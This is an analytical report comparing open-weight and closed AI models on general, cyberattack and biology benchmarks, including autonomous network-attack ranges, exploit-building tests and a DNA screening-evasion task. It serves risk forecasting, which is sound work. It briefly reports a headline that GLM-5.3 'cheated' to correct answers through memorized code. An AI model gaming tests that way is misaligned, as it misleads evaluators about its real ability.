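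### Is the lag shrinking?

Cloutier and colleagues, who write for the research firm SemiAnalysis, argue that open-weight models are catching up faster. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and test each era's models on benchmarks from that era. They find that with each new era, the time open-weight models took to catch up with the first leading closed model fell by about half. In the reasoning era it took 8.5 months, from OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 to an updated DeepSeek R1 in May 2025. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

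Three eras are little evidence for a trend, and the lag in the last one depends on which model it is measured from. Cloutier and colleagues start the agent era with Opus 4.5 because experts considered it the first reliable agent. But GPT-5.2 came out less than three weeks later and scored higher on their tests, and open-weight models took six months to pass it. Measured from GPT-5.2, the lag would have fallen from 8.5 months to six, rather than by half.

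Other tests also disagree about how far open-weight models lagged in the reasoning era. WeirdML is a private benchmark in which models write code for 19 unusual machine-learning problems. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a 2025 analysis of its results, found that no open-weight model had caught up with the o1 generation after 11 months, including the updated R1, which Cloutier and colleagues count as having closed the gap. The 17-benchmark analysis found that the original R1 had crossed several of o1-preview's thresholds after only 4.3 months. All three results could be correct, since R1 may have caught up on standard mathematics problems long before it could handle unfamiliar coding tasks. WeirdML is one of the eight private tests in the 17-benchmark analysis, and the same people run both, so the two aren't independent evidence for a growing lag.

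A single index can be misleading, as a forecast from June 2026 shows. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, drew a straight line through the lags on the Artificial Analysis index and found that it reached zero on 3 December 2026. He was skeptical of the result, and when he repeated the calculation for 18 benchmarks, the average lag was almost flat at just under five months for the whole period. On 3 December, Raschka calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, was 93 days behind and that Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

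That 93-day lag is at the short end of current estimates, as is the 3.4 months that yaroslavvb calculated for GLM-5.2, which CAISI put at about six months behind. The lag in time can be short even when the best closed model scores much higher. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The gap between the best closed and open-weight models on that index was nine points in June, but this is not directly comparable with the 18-point gap in November, because Artificial Analysis changed its method between the two dates and added tests on which Chinese models do worse.

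Tom's Hardware also reports Mozilla's September estimate of a three-to-six-month lag, and forecasts that the lag could widen to nine months as Chinese developers lose access to advanced chips and to the outputs of closed models. Overall, the evidence suggests that the lag has fluctuated around half a year since 2024, with no clear trend.

### Why a general lag is only a first guess for a dangerous skill

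The indexes behind these estimates are averages, mostly of mathematics, science questions and programming, so a model can be stronger or weaker on one skill than it is overall. GLM-5.2 was about six months behind overall, but CAISI found it similar in cybersecurity to Claude Opus 4.6, which was a little over four months old.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, showed the opposite pattern. Cloutier and colleagues write that it may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on their composite of agent tasks, which would put it level with the frontier. But The Decoder reports that it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin when evaluators tested its ability to exploit software flaws. An estimate based on its general score would have greatly understated its lag in that skill.

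Developers' choices can cause such differences. They work hard on programming because it sells, but they may leave out training data on a dangerous subject or have little reason to collect it. Few companies advertise their scores on weapons-relevant tests, so developers are less tempted to train for those tests. The longer lags on private tests may therefore be a better starting point than the lags on public ones, although GLM-5.2's cyber result shows that a dangerous skill can also be ahead of the average.

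Task length also matters. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suggests that open-weight models can look strong but sometimes generalise less well than closed ones. He bases this on AISI's cyber results, in which the lag was longer on a complete simulated attack than on short, separate tasks. Most tests in the general indexes are short. A weapons project would be long and would involve problems that no benchmark contains, so those indexes could understate the lag on such a project.

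## How far behind are they on cyberattack tasks?

In 2026 evaluations, the best open-weight models were about four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyberattack tasks. The lag was shorter on tasks that test a single skill and longer on complete attacks. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, improved on their predecessors by an unusually large amount. By autumn, one open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, had come close to Mythos Preview on some tests but not all.

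### Short tasks and complete attacks

In its July 2026 study, AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, each a candidate for the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it came out. It began with 70 narrow tasks in areas such as finding and exploiting flaws, attacking websites, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program operates without its source code). AISI sorts the tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them:

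- technical non-expert: 18 tasks, for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security
- apprentice: 25 tasks, for people with one to three years in security
- practitioner: 19 tasks, for people with three to ten years
- expert: 8 tasks, for people with more than ten years

Each model had five attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) per attempt. GLM-5.2 had about the same average success rate as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

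AISI found that GLM-5.2 kept up with those models at all four levels. The evidence is weakest at the top level, where a single task changes the average by 12.5 percentage points. AISI used 70 of its 96 tasks to allow comparison with older results, which doesn't seem to have affected the measured lag. When it ran all 96 with 50 million tokens per task, the open-weight models still matched the same closed models.

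AISI also tested complete attacks on "The Last Ones", the 32-step cyber range mentioned earlier. It simulates a company network of about 20 machines, and the attack begins after the intruder has gained initial access. AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish the attack. Each model had ten runs, with up to 100 million tokens per run.

GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. It reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until it stalled at step 11. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the leading closed model on cyber tasks. V4-Pro therefore lagged by at least seven months on the range, so AISI's headline figure of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better.

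AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has only a few ranges, although the others gave broadly similar results. It also can't tell why a model stalls. GLM-5.2 may have lacked the skill for a particular step or lost track of a long plan. This matters for forecasting because better general training for long tasks could fix the second problem without any new knowledge of hacking.

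The true lag may be a little shorter than AISI's figures. AISI made no special effort to bring out the models' full ability through prompts, tools or further training (known as elicitation), and it expects that this slightly lowered the open-weight scores. It also ran the open-weight models through outside hosting companies, which could have lowered their scores too, as described earlier. The ranges are easier than well-defended networks because they have no human defenders or defensive software, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. Completing an attack on a range therefore doesn't show that a model, open or closed, could attack a well-defended network. This limitation would affect the lag only if one group of models were better than the other at avoiding detection, which the ranges don't test.

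AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It tested them internally and has published only the range, so outsiders can't check how much of the improvement comes from the choice of models. Other results from around that time are compatible with that range. In CAISI's tests, Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from November 2025, solved 40% of Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles. Claude Opus 4, which was more than five months older, solved 46.9%, and GPT-5 solved 73.5%. On another test, which uses flaws in web applications, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5% and Opus 4 scored 66.7%.

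Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, estimated that open-weight models were about 5.7 months behind when Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex were the leading closed models, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The firm used 291 tasks and compared the models with ten security professionals. Its estimate is in the middle of AISI's range for 2026, which makes it more likely that the lag shrank after 2025.

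### GLM-5.2 on CAISI's tests

CAISI also found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, which agrees with AISI's result on narrow tasks. CAISI's July report gives scores on two tests, ExploitBench and CTF-Archive.

ExploitBench covers 41 flaws found since 2023 in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can (a program or input that takes advantage of the flaw). Each flaw has 16 possible achievements, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker wants. The score is the share of all achievements reached, so a model can score well without ever completing an exploit.

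CTF-Archive has 285 difficult "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. The score is the share of challenges solved.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | not tested | 32% (estimate) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
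| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

CAISI put GLM-5.2 only four months behind the frontier, yet Mythos Preview scored more than two and a half times as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. The lag can be that short despite the gap in scores because GLM-5.2 had matched the last leading model before the April jump, but not Mythos Preview.

Which model leads also depends on the test. Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench but somewhat behind it on CTF-Archive. Opus 4.6 solved 46% of the CTF-Archive challenges in CAISI's May tests, so GLM-5.2 may have been slightly behind it there, although the difference is small and could be due to chance. CAISI's overall judgement combines these two tests with two older ones, using the statistical method described earlier.

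### The jump of April 2026

AISI also measures cyber ability by the length of the tasks that models can complete, where length is the time a human expert would need. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded the faster trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Both models solved nearly all of the longest tasks in the set, so those tasks were no longer hard enough to measure their full ability.

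The change was clearer on the cyber ranges. Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, finishing it in six of ten runs, and GPT-5.5 finished it in three of ten. Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system, in three of ten runs. Industrial control systems are closer than office networks to the equipment that people's lives can depend on.

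Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) measures the size of the jump. Epoch combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, including AISI's narrow tasks and ranges, ExploitBench and Cybench, into a single score called the Cyber ECI. The method is a modified version of the one it uses for its general index. Epoch then drew a straight line through the scores of leading models since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), so its score in April 2026 was one the trend would have reached around November. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

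Some observers had thought that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equal. Epoch says this was partly because some evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April. Several of the first comparisons also used tests on which both models scored near the maximum. The difference appeared on harder tests, such as ExploitBench.

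The jump is clearest in building exploits. Epoch is less sure how much Mythos Preview improved on earlier models at finding the flaws that attackers exploit. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was offering its partners up to $100 million of free use, so they may have found more flaws because they searched more. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already checked it with other AI tools, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw that those tools had missed.

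Open-weight models may therefore have lagged less in finding flaws than in exploiting them. AISLE, a security start-up, claims that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to show what Mythos Preview could do. This is limited evidence, because recognising a flaw in preselected code may be much easier than finding it in a large program.

The earlier trend for closed models would not have reached Mythos Preview's score until November 2026. If open-weight models had kept following that trend five months behind, they would have matched the score in roughly April 2027, a year after Mythos Preview's release. With Epoch's 90% interval, the estimate ranges from December 2026 to October 2027.

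### Kimi K3: three lags for one model

Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the first major test of whether open-weight models were catching up sooner than that. Moonshot offered it through its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American evaluators, UK AISI and CAISI, tested it together, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives enough results to calculate its lag in several ways.

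| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading US models | Closed model matched | Lag at 16 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing The Last Ones at least once | 1 of 10 runs | up to 7 of 10 runs | Mythos Preview (April) | about 3 months |
| Average progress on The Last Ones | step 17 of 32 | step 28.5 | Opus 4.6 (February) | about 5 months |
| Full exploits on ExploitBench | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average | none | unknown |

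Counting from the planned publication of the weights would add eleven days to each lag.

The three-month figure is the least reliable of these. Kimi K3 completed the range once, while Mythos Preview had completed it six times in ten, so the two match only if a single success is enough. Luck also has a large effect with so few runs. A model that finishes the range 10% of the time would fail all ten runs about 35% of the time, and if Kimi K3 had failed all of its runs, its lag would have looked much longer. Earlier closed models may also have been able to finish the range occasionally but failed in all ten of their runs.

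Even so, the evaluators conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

Average progress is a steadier measure because it uses all ten runs, but it still depends heavily on the successful one. If the ten runs averaged 17 steps and one of them reached 32, the other nine averaged about 15. The comparison with Opus 4.6 relies on an average of about 16 steps for that model. AISI's July study doesn't state that number, but it does show that Opus 4.6 got further than GLM-5.2, which stalled at step 11. Because their averages differ by only about one step, Kimi K3 and Opus 4.6 are best treated as level.

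The comparison is also only fair if the models had similar token budgets, which can change results a great deal. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3-Codex could complete 3.1-hour tasks half the time with a limit of two million tokens, and 10.5-hour tasks half the time with ten million. For The Last Ones, AISI's July study and the Kimi K3 assessment both allowed 100 million tokens per run, and GLM-5.2 reached about step 11 in both. If the 16-step average for Opus 4.6 came from runs with a smaller budget, it would understate that model's ability. Opus 4.6 might then be ahead of Kimi K3, which would make the lag longer than five months.

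On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% and the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 reached an average of about five of the 16 achievements for each flaw, and the leading models reached about twelve. Neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 produced an exploit that could run code of the attacker's choice, which is the most serious result because it gives the attacker control of the target. Open-weight models had therefore not matched the leading closed models at full exploits by July. They were at least three months behind Mythos Preview, and the gap was still growing.

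GLM-5.2's score here is three points higher than in CAISI's own report two weeks earlier. Chance would not easily explain the difference, so the test settings probably differed, and comparing ExploitBench scores only within one assessment is safer. The assessment is also preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the evaluators could run, and their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability has a wide margin of error because it uses ExploitBench alone.

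### How close GLM-5.3 came

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2, and held back the weights for about two weeks. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes all the improvement to further training of the same underlying model and claims cyber ability grew faster than the company expected.

Z.ai's own results show a large gain in building exploits. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. CAISI had measured 57.2% for the older Mythos Preview and 40.7% for GPT-5.5, so if the scores are comparable, GLM-5.3 had overtaken GPT-5.5 and nearly caught up with Mythos Preview. Z.ai's figure for Mythos 5 is close to the 76.2% that AISI and CAISI found for the leading American models, which suggests its set-up was not wildly different from theirs.

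Anthropic also ran ExploitBench, counting only full exploits. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. These rates, 12% and 14%, are too close to tell apart. By this measure, GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview after a little over four months, or nearly five if the lag is measured to the publication of its weights. That is well before April 2027, the date from the rough calculation above, and before the start of that calculation's range.

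Both companies had reasons to present GLM-5.3 as highly capable, since Z.ai was advertising it and Anthropic was warning against releasing such models openly. But other evidence also shows that the model can produce full exploits. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, used GLM-5.3 to build working exploits for six releases of Firefox. On a private Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 failed all 100. That rate is low, but it places GLM-5.3 above the level open-weight models had reached in June.

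A high score on another test, CyberGym, is much weaker evidence about the lag. In this test, the model gets a description of each flaw and has to make the program crash, although Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) calls it a test of finding known flaws. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, slightly more than the 83.8% that Z.ai reported for Mythos 5. Epoch AI considers the test essentially saturated, so a difference of less than one point doesn't show that GLM-5.3 was ahead.

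GLM-5.3 fell further behind Mythos 5 when both models had more time. In a timed test that Z.ai ran, GLM-5.3 completed 105 exploit tasks in two hours, while Mythos 5 completed 181. In six hours, they completed 130 and 247, so the gap grew from 76 tasks to 117. Similarly, AISI's study found a longer lag on complete attacks than on short tasks.

Irregular, a security company, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multistage attacks modelled on real incidents. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular first saw similar progress in closed models with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. If GLM-5.3 only matched GPT-5.2, it lagged by eight months on these attacks. This is a rough upper limit, because Irregular describes continued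 progress through the models of 2026, and GLM-5.3 may have matched a later one. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical assessment.

In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in well-known open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs it reviewed, code memorized from training helped the model. A model that has memorized the original code can spot the change without working out why it is dangerous. Irregular has seen the same in closed models, so memorization inflates scores on both sides, and it distorts the measured lag only if it helps one side more.

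Z.ai published no cyber scores for GLM-5.2 but used them to promote GLM-5.3, so it now has a reason to train for cyber tests. ExploitBench and CyberGym are easier to train for because they are public, so private tests like Irregular's should now count for more when judging Z.ai's models.

On this evidence, GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview at exploiting flaws in one widely studied piece of software. There is no comparable evidence that it could carry out a whole attack as reliably as Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in most of its runs.

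### Why the cyber lag can look longer or shorter than the general lag

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, October 2026) found that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on the Cyber ECI and matched the closed frontier of 6–7 months earlier. That lag is longer than Epoch's estimate for general ability, whereas CAISI had found that GLM-5.2 was further behind in general ability than on cyber tasks.

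| Source | Ability | Open-weight models | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Best available each day | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 by a stricter rule) |
| Lee and Barry | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | about 6 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | about 4 months |
| CAISI, reported by The Straits Times | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | about 4 months |

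The two cyber estimates for GLM-5.3 are roughly consistent if they are counted back from different dates. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare "today's best open-weight model" with closed models from 6–7 months ago, which suggests that Epoch counted back from October, when it published the estimate. Counting back from 16 October gives a date between mid-March and mid-April. CAISI's four months, counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, also leads to April. Both evaluators would then place GLM-5.3 near the closed frontier of early spring, and most of the difference between their lags would be the two months between August and October.

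Mythos Preview came out on 7 April, in the middle of Epoch's window, so those dates don't show whether GLM-5.3 was level with Mythos Preview or only with the weaker models that led until then. If Epoch instead counted back from August, GLM-5.3 would be level with the leading models of about February, such as Opus 4.6. That is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's private test, where GLM-5.3 solved tasks that Opus 4.6 could not.

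Timing also explains part of the difference between Epoch's cyber and general figures. The general estimate is an average over the first five months of 2026, so it includes days on which a strong open-weight model had just come out. The cyber estimate is for a single point in time, about two months after GLM-5.3's release. Under Epoch's stricter rule for a match, the general lag was six months, almost the same as the cyber lag. Epoch's results therefore give only weak evidence that open-weight models are further behind on cyber tasks than in general.

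The choice of tests may add to the difference. Most of the benchmarks in the Cyber ECI measure how well a model builds exploits, which is where Mythos Preview improved most. An index with more tasks on recognising flaws, or on the simpler skills in AISI's narrow set, would probably have shown a smaller jump in April and a shorter lag afterwards.

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show the opposite, a shorter lag on cyber tasks than in general ability, for different reasons. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 in general ability and Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. Those two closed models came out about two months apart, so a fairly small difference in GLM-5.2's scores could have made the two lags equal. The general result also includes PortBench, on which GLM-5.2 did badly. On cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched a model released just before the April jump, so the jump greatly increased the score gap but added nothing to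 the lag.

The difference between the cyber and general lags could grow after October. Kimi K3.1 Pro became the leading open-weight model in general ability in November, but Moonshot had removed cybersecurity data from the model's training set. If GLM-5.3 is still the best open-weight model on cyber tasks, the cyber lag, as Epoch measures it, is still growing, even though the general lag has shortened.

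## How far behind are they on virology and other biology tasks?

No published estimate of the lag in biology is based on as much testing as the cyber estimates are. The best direct comparison covers two open-weight models from early 2026 on three computer tasks involving DNA. By a rough calculation, they are five to seven months behind frontier models on the task most relevant to misuse. They are eight months or more behind on the other two tasks, but the results on those tasks are erratic. Half a year, the same as the general lag, is a reasonable guess for biology, though the evidence is thin.

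### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known test in this area is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), published in April 2025 by Jasper Götting and colleagues at SecureBio, an American biosecurity research group, and the Center for AI Safety. Its 322 questions describe situations in a virology lab, often with an image, and ask what went wrong or what to do next. Many depend on tacit knowledge, which people learn through lab work and seldom write down. The questions cover methods with both beneficial and harmful uses but leave out openly hazardous material.

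VCT is one of the three publicly described biology tests that AI developers use most, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. The question writers tried to make the answers impossible to find on the internet. Guessing doesn't help much either, because a model has to select every correct statement from a list. A list of five statements would have 32 possible selections, so a random guess would be right about 3% of the time.

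Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in April 2025 and outscored 94% of the experts on the same questions.

A year later, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%. This was SecureBio's highest result so far, and it beat every expert who had taken the test, which only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, scored 48%, between o3 and GPT-5.5, according to the *Biological weapons development* page of TakeOverBench, an independent tracker of dangerous capabilities.

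Judging by these scores, the closed frontier on VCT rose by about 8 points in twelve months, or 0.7 points a month. At that pace, two open-weight models that scored only two points apart would have lags about three months apart.

SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's score as 52.0% plus or minus 0.3, but this margin seems to cover only variation between repeated runs. A different set of 322 questions, equally hard on average, could have moved the score by two or three points, equivalent to a lag of three or four months. Giving both models the same questions removes some of this error, but not all of it, because the questions may happen to suit one model better.

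SecureBio includes open-weight models in the charts of its GPT-5.5 report but does not discuss their scores or calculate a lag. The closed models' scores can still be used to estimate the lag of a future open-weight model. If an open-weight model released in December 2026 scored 48% on VCT, it would be about a year behind, because Opus 4.5 had reached that score by November 2025. If it scored 52%, it would be about eight months behind GPT-5.5.

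### SecureBio's other tests

SecureBio has built several related tests, and GPT-5.5 took all of these:

- The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers techniques that every molecular biology lab needs. GPT-5.5 scored 56.2%.
- The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers practical work with a few kinds of virus that experts consider especially open to misuse. GPT-5.5 scored 64.7%.
- World Class Biology (WCB) has 96 questions on advanced knowledge that only a handful of specialists possess. Models answer in their own words. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%.
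- ABC-Bench has three tasks in which an agent designs DNA sequences or programs a laboratory robot.
- ABLE has nine tasks in which an agent plans a protein design project and carries it out with specialised biological models.

GPT-5.5 outscored every expert on MBCT and HPCT, and all but one on WCB. That expert had answered only two questions in their own field. On ABC-Bench, GPT-5.5 equalled or beat GPT-5.4 on every task, but it set no records. Its biological reasoning was good, but it lost some points through simple mistakes, such as wrong indentation in a program.

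MBCT, HPCT and WCB test knowledge, while ABC-Bench and ABLE test whether a model can complete a task on a computer. None of them tests whether a person with the model's help would succeed in a laboratory. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* calls the link between benchmark scores and real-world risk an open question.

### Two open-weight models on ABC-Bench

Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, published scores for two open-weight models, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5, next to those of six closed models. Each model attempted each task ten times, with the most reasoning effort that its provider allowed. The tasks were:

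- Fragment Design: design pieces of DNA that a commercial supplier can make and that join up into a longer sequence.
- Screening Evasion: find out whether an agent could get a sequence past the checks that suppliers use to catch dangerous orders.
- Liquid Handling Robot: write a program that makes a laboratory robot carry out a standard DNA procedure.

A computer marked the answers and gave partial credit. The scores below leave out any attempts that a model refused.

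| Model | Released | Fragment Design | Screening Evasion | Liquid Handling Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 96% | 39% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 71%* | refused over 90% | 93% |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | January 2026 | 75% | 44% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 100%* | refused all | 90% |
| Qwen3.5 (open-weight) | February 2026 | 76% | 57% | 57% |
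| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 70%* | refused all | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 94% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 91% | refused all | 73% |
| Human experts (average) | | 33% | 22% | 20% |

*The model refused at least half of the attempts.

On Fragment Design, both open-weight models scored about 20 points below Claude Sonnet 4, a difference far too large to be due to luck in the ten runs. Claude Sonnet 4 came out in May 2025, eight months before Kimi K2.5 and almost nine before Qwen3.5, so the open-weight models lagged closed models by at least eight months.

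But Fragment Design doesn't rank models by general ability. GPT-5.4 also scored below Sonnet 4, although it is much more capable overall, and by the same reasoning it would be more than nine months "behind". The task may depend on following specifications closely in a particular way that Sonnet 4 happened to be good at, so the eight-month lag on this task shouldn't be taken as the lag in biology.

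Screening Evasion is more informative. Sonnet 4 scored 39% in May 2025 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78% in February 2026, and the two open-weight models fall between them. There are no scores for closed models from the months in between, but it is possible to estimate when the closed frontier passed each open-weight model. If it rose steadily from 39% to 78%, it gained about 4.3 points a month:

- Kimi K2.5: 5 points above Sonnet 4, a level the frontier would have passed in late June 2025, seven months before the model's release.
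- Qwen3.5: 18 points above Sonnet 4, a level the frontier would have passed in late September 2025, almost five months before the model's release.

These estimates are rough. They draw a straight line between the scores of two models from different companies, but progress may have come in one jump. If that jump came with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was released only days after Qwen3.5, there was hardly any lag. The estimates also assume that Sonnet 4 was at the frontier in May 2025. Claude Opus 4, released the same day, might have scored higher if it had answered, which would make the lags longer.

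The Liquid Handling Robot results don't establish how far Kimi K2.5 lags behind frontier models. It appears to have no lag when compared with GPT-5.4, which got the same score and came out more than a month later, but Opus 4 had scored 93% eight months before Kimi K2.5 was released. The standard errors are also large, at 11 points for Kimi K2.5 and 12 for GPT-5.4, so ten more runs could easily have put either model ahead of the other.

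### How much ABC-Bench can show

SecureBio considers Screening Evasion perhaps the most relevant of the three tasks to biosecurity. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* explains that this task has no published protocol and requires some biological creativity, while the other two rely on well-documented procedures. The models that attempted it generally did worse on it than on the other two. The best closed model beat the best open-weight one by 21 points, a slightly smaller gap than on the other tasks.

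Difficult tasks are also the most useful for comparing recent models. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used item response theory to find which test tasks still separate one generation of models from the next. Many no longer do, and recent progress is concentrated in difficult tasks that are thought to matter more for real-world risk. An open-weight model could therefore match the frontier on most biology questions and still be well behind on the hard ones. ABC-Bench is already becoming less able to separate the strongest models, since at least one closed model has a perfect score on both Fragment Design and the robot task.

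All three tasks also involve programming. Liu and colleagues call this the benchmark's most important limitation, because an agent that can find and understand the biology can then do well by writing code. Open-weight developers work hard to improve their models' programming, so these models may look better on ABC-Bench than they would on a test of laboratory judgement.

Even so, both open-weight models did better than the median expert on all three tasks. The experts were biologists with a doctorate or similar experience who could program in Python, and they had up to five hours for each task. Kimi K2.5 ranked at the 58th percentile of experts on Fragment Design, the 69th on Screening Evasion and the 100th on the robot task. Qwen3.5 ranked at about the 90th percentile on all three.

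The comparison probably overstates how well the models do against experts. Only 9 to 13 experts completed each task, and they had to write code for design work that they would normally do with dedicated software or by hand. Still, it shows that an open-weight model can be months behind the frontier and yet better than many trained people at a narrow task.

The scores may also understate what a model can do with a person helping. In June 2025, Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini-high control a real laboratory robot, using a standard commercial kit. A human assistant described the set-up, passed on error messages and otherwise let the model's program run unchanged. The DNA came out as intended in all three attempts, a better success rate than in simulation. Liu and colleagues suspect that in simulation the model didn't always check its own work. If open-weight models lose points for the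 same reason, a person who tells them about their errors could help them recover some of those points.

By the middle of 2026, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5 were no longer the best open-weight models, and the government evaluations of their successors contain little about biology. CAISI included sensitive biology questions in its assessment of GLM-5.2, but measured only how often and in how much detail the model answered, not whether its answers were correct. A detailed wrong answer would therefore count as much as a detailed correct one. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI is about cyber capabilities.

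CAISI's closest measure of biological ability is FrontierScience, a set of olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology. GLM-5.2 scored 74.5%, GPT-5.5 scored 79.0% and Mythos Preview scored 83.0%, each with a standard error of about three points. The gap between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 could be due to chance. These scores fit the general pattern of open-weight models being close to the frontier on well-defined science questions, but they combine all three subjects, and olympiad problems have little to do with laboratory work.

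### Where the "four months" figure comes from

In July 2026, SecureBio wrote that closed models were ahead of open-weight ones "by around 4 months". This figure is probably not a biology result, even though SecureBio specialises in biology.

The four-month figure appears in SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, which introduces a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology questions. That test can't measure how far behind a model is in ability. SecureBio gives no source or method for the figure, which refers to the models' capabilities in general.

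In late May, Epoch AI had published an estimate of a four-month lag in general capability. The estimate soon reached people who follow AI in biology, when the newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) opened with it. SecureBio most likely took the number from Epoch, so its figure should not count as a second, independent estimate or as evidence about virology.

SecureBio might instead have calculated the four-month figure from its own data. Its public dashboard has all its model scores, covering more than three years, nine companies and over a dozen measures, all run with identical settings. The dashboard includes a Bio Capabilities Index (BCI), which combines several biology tests into one score by the same method as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anyone could use the BCI to calculate a biology lag the way Epoch does for general ability. But if the four-month figure came from the BCI,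 it would be the first such result, and SecureBio would probably have mentioned that.

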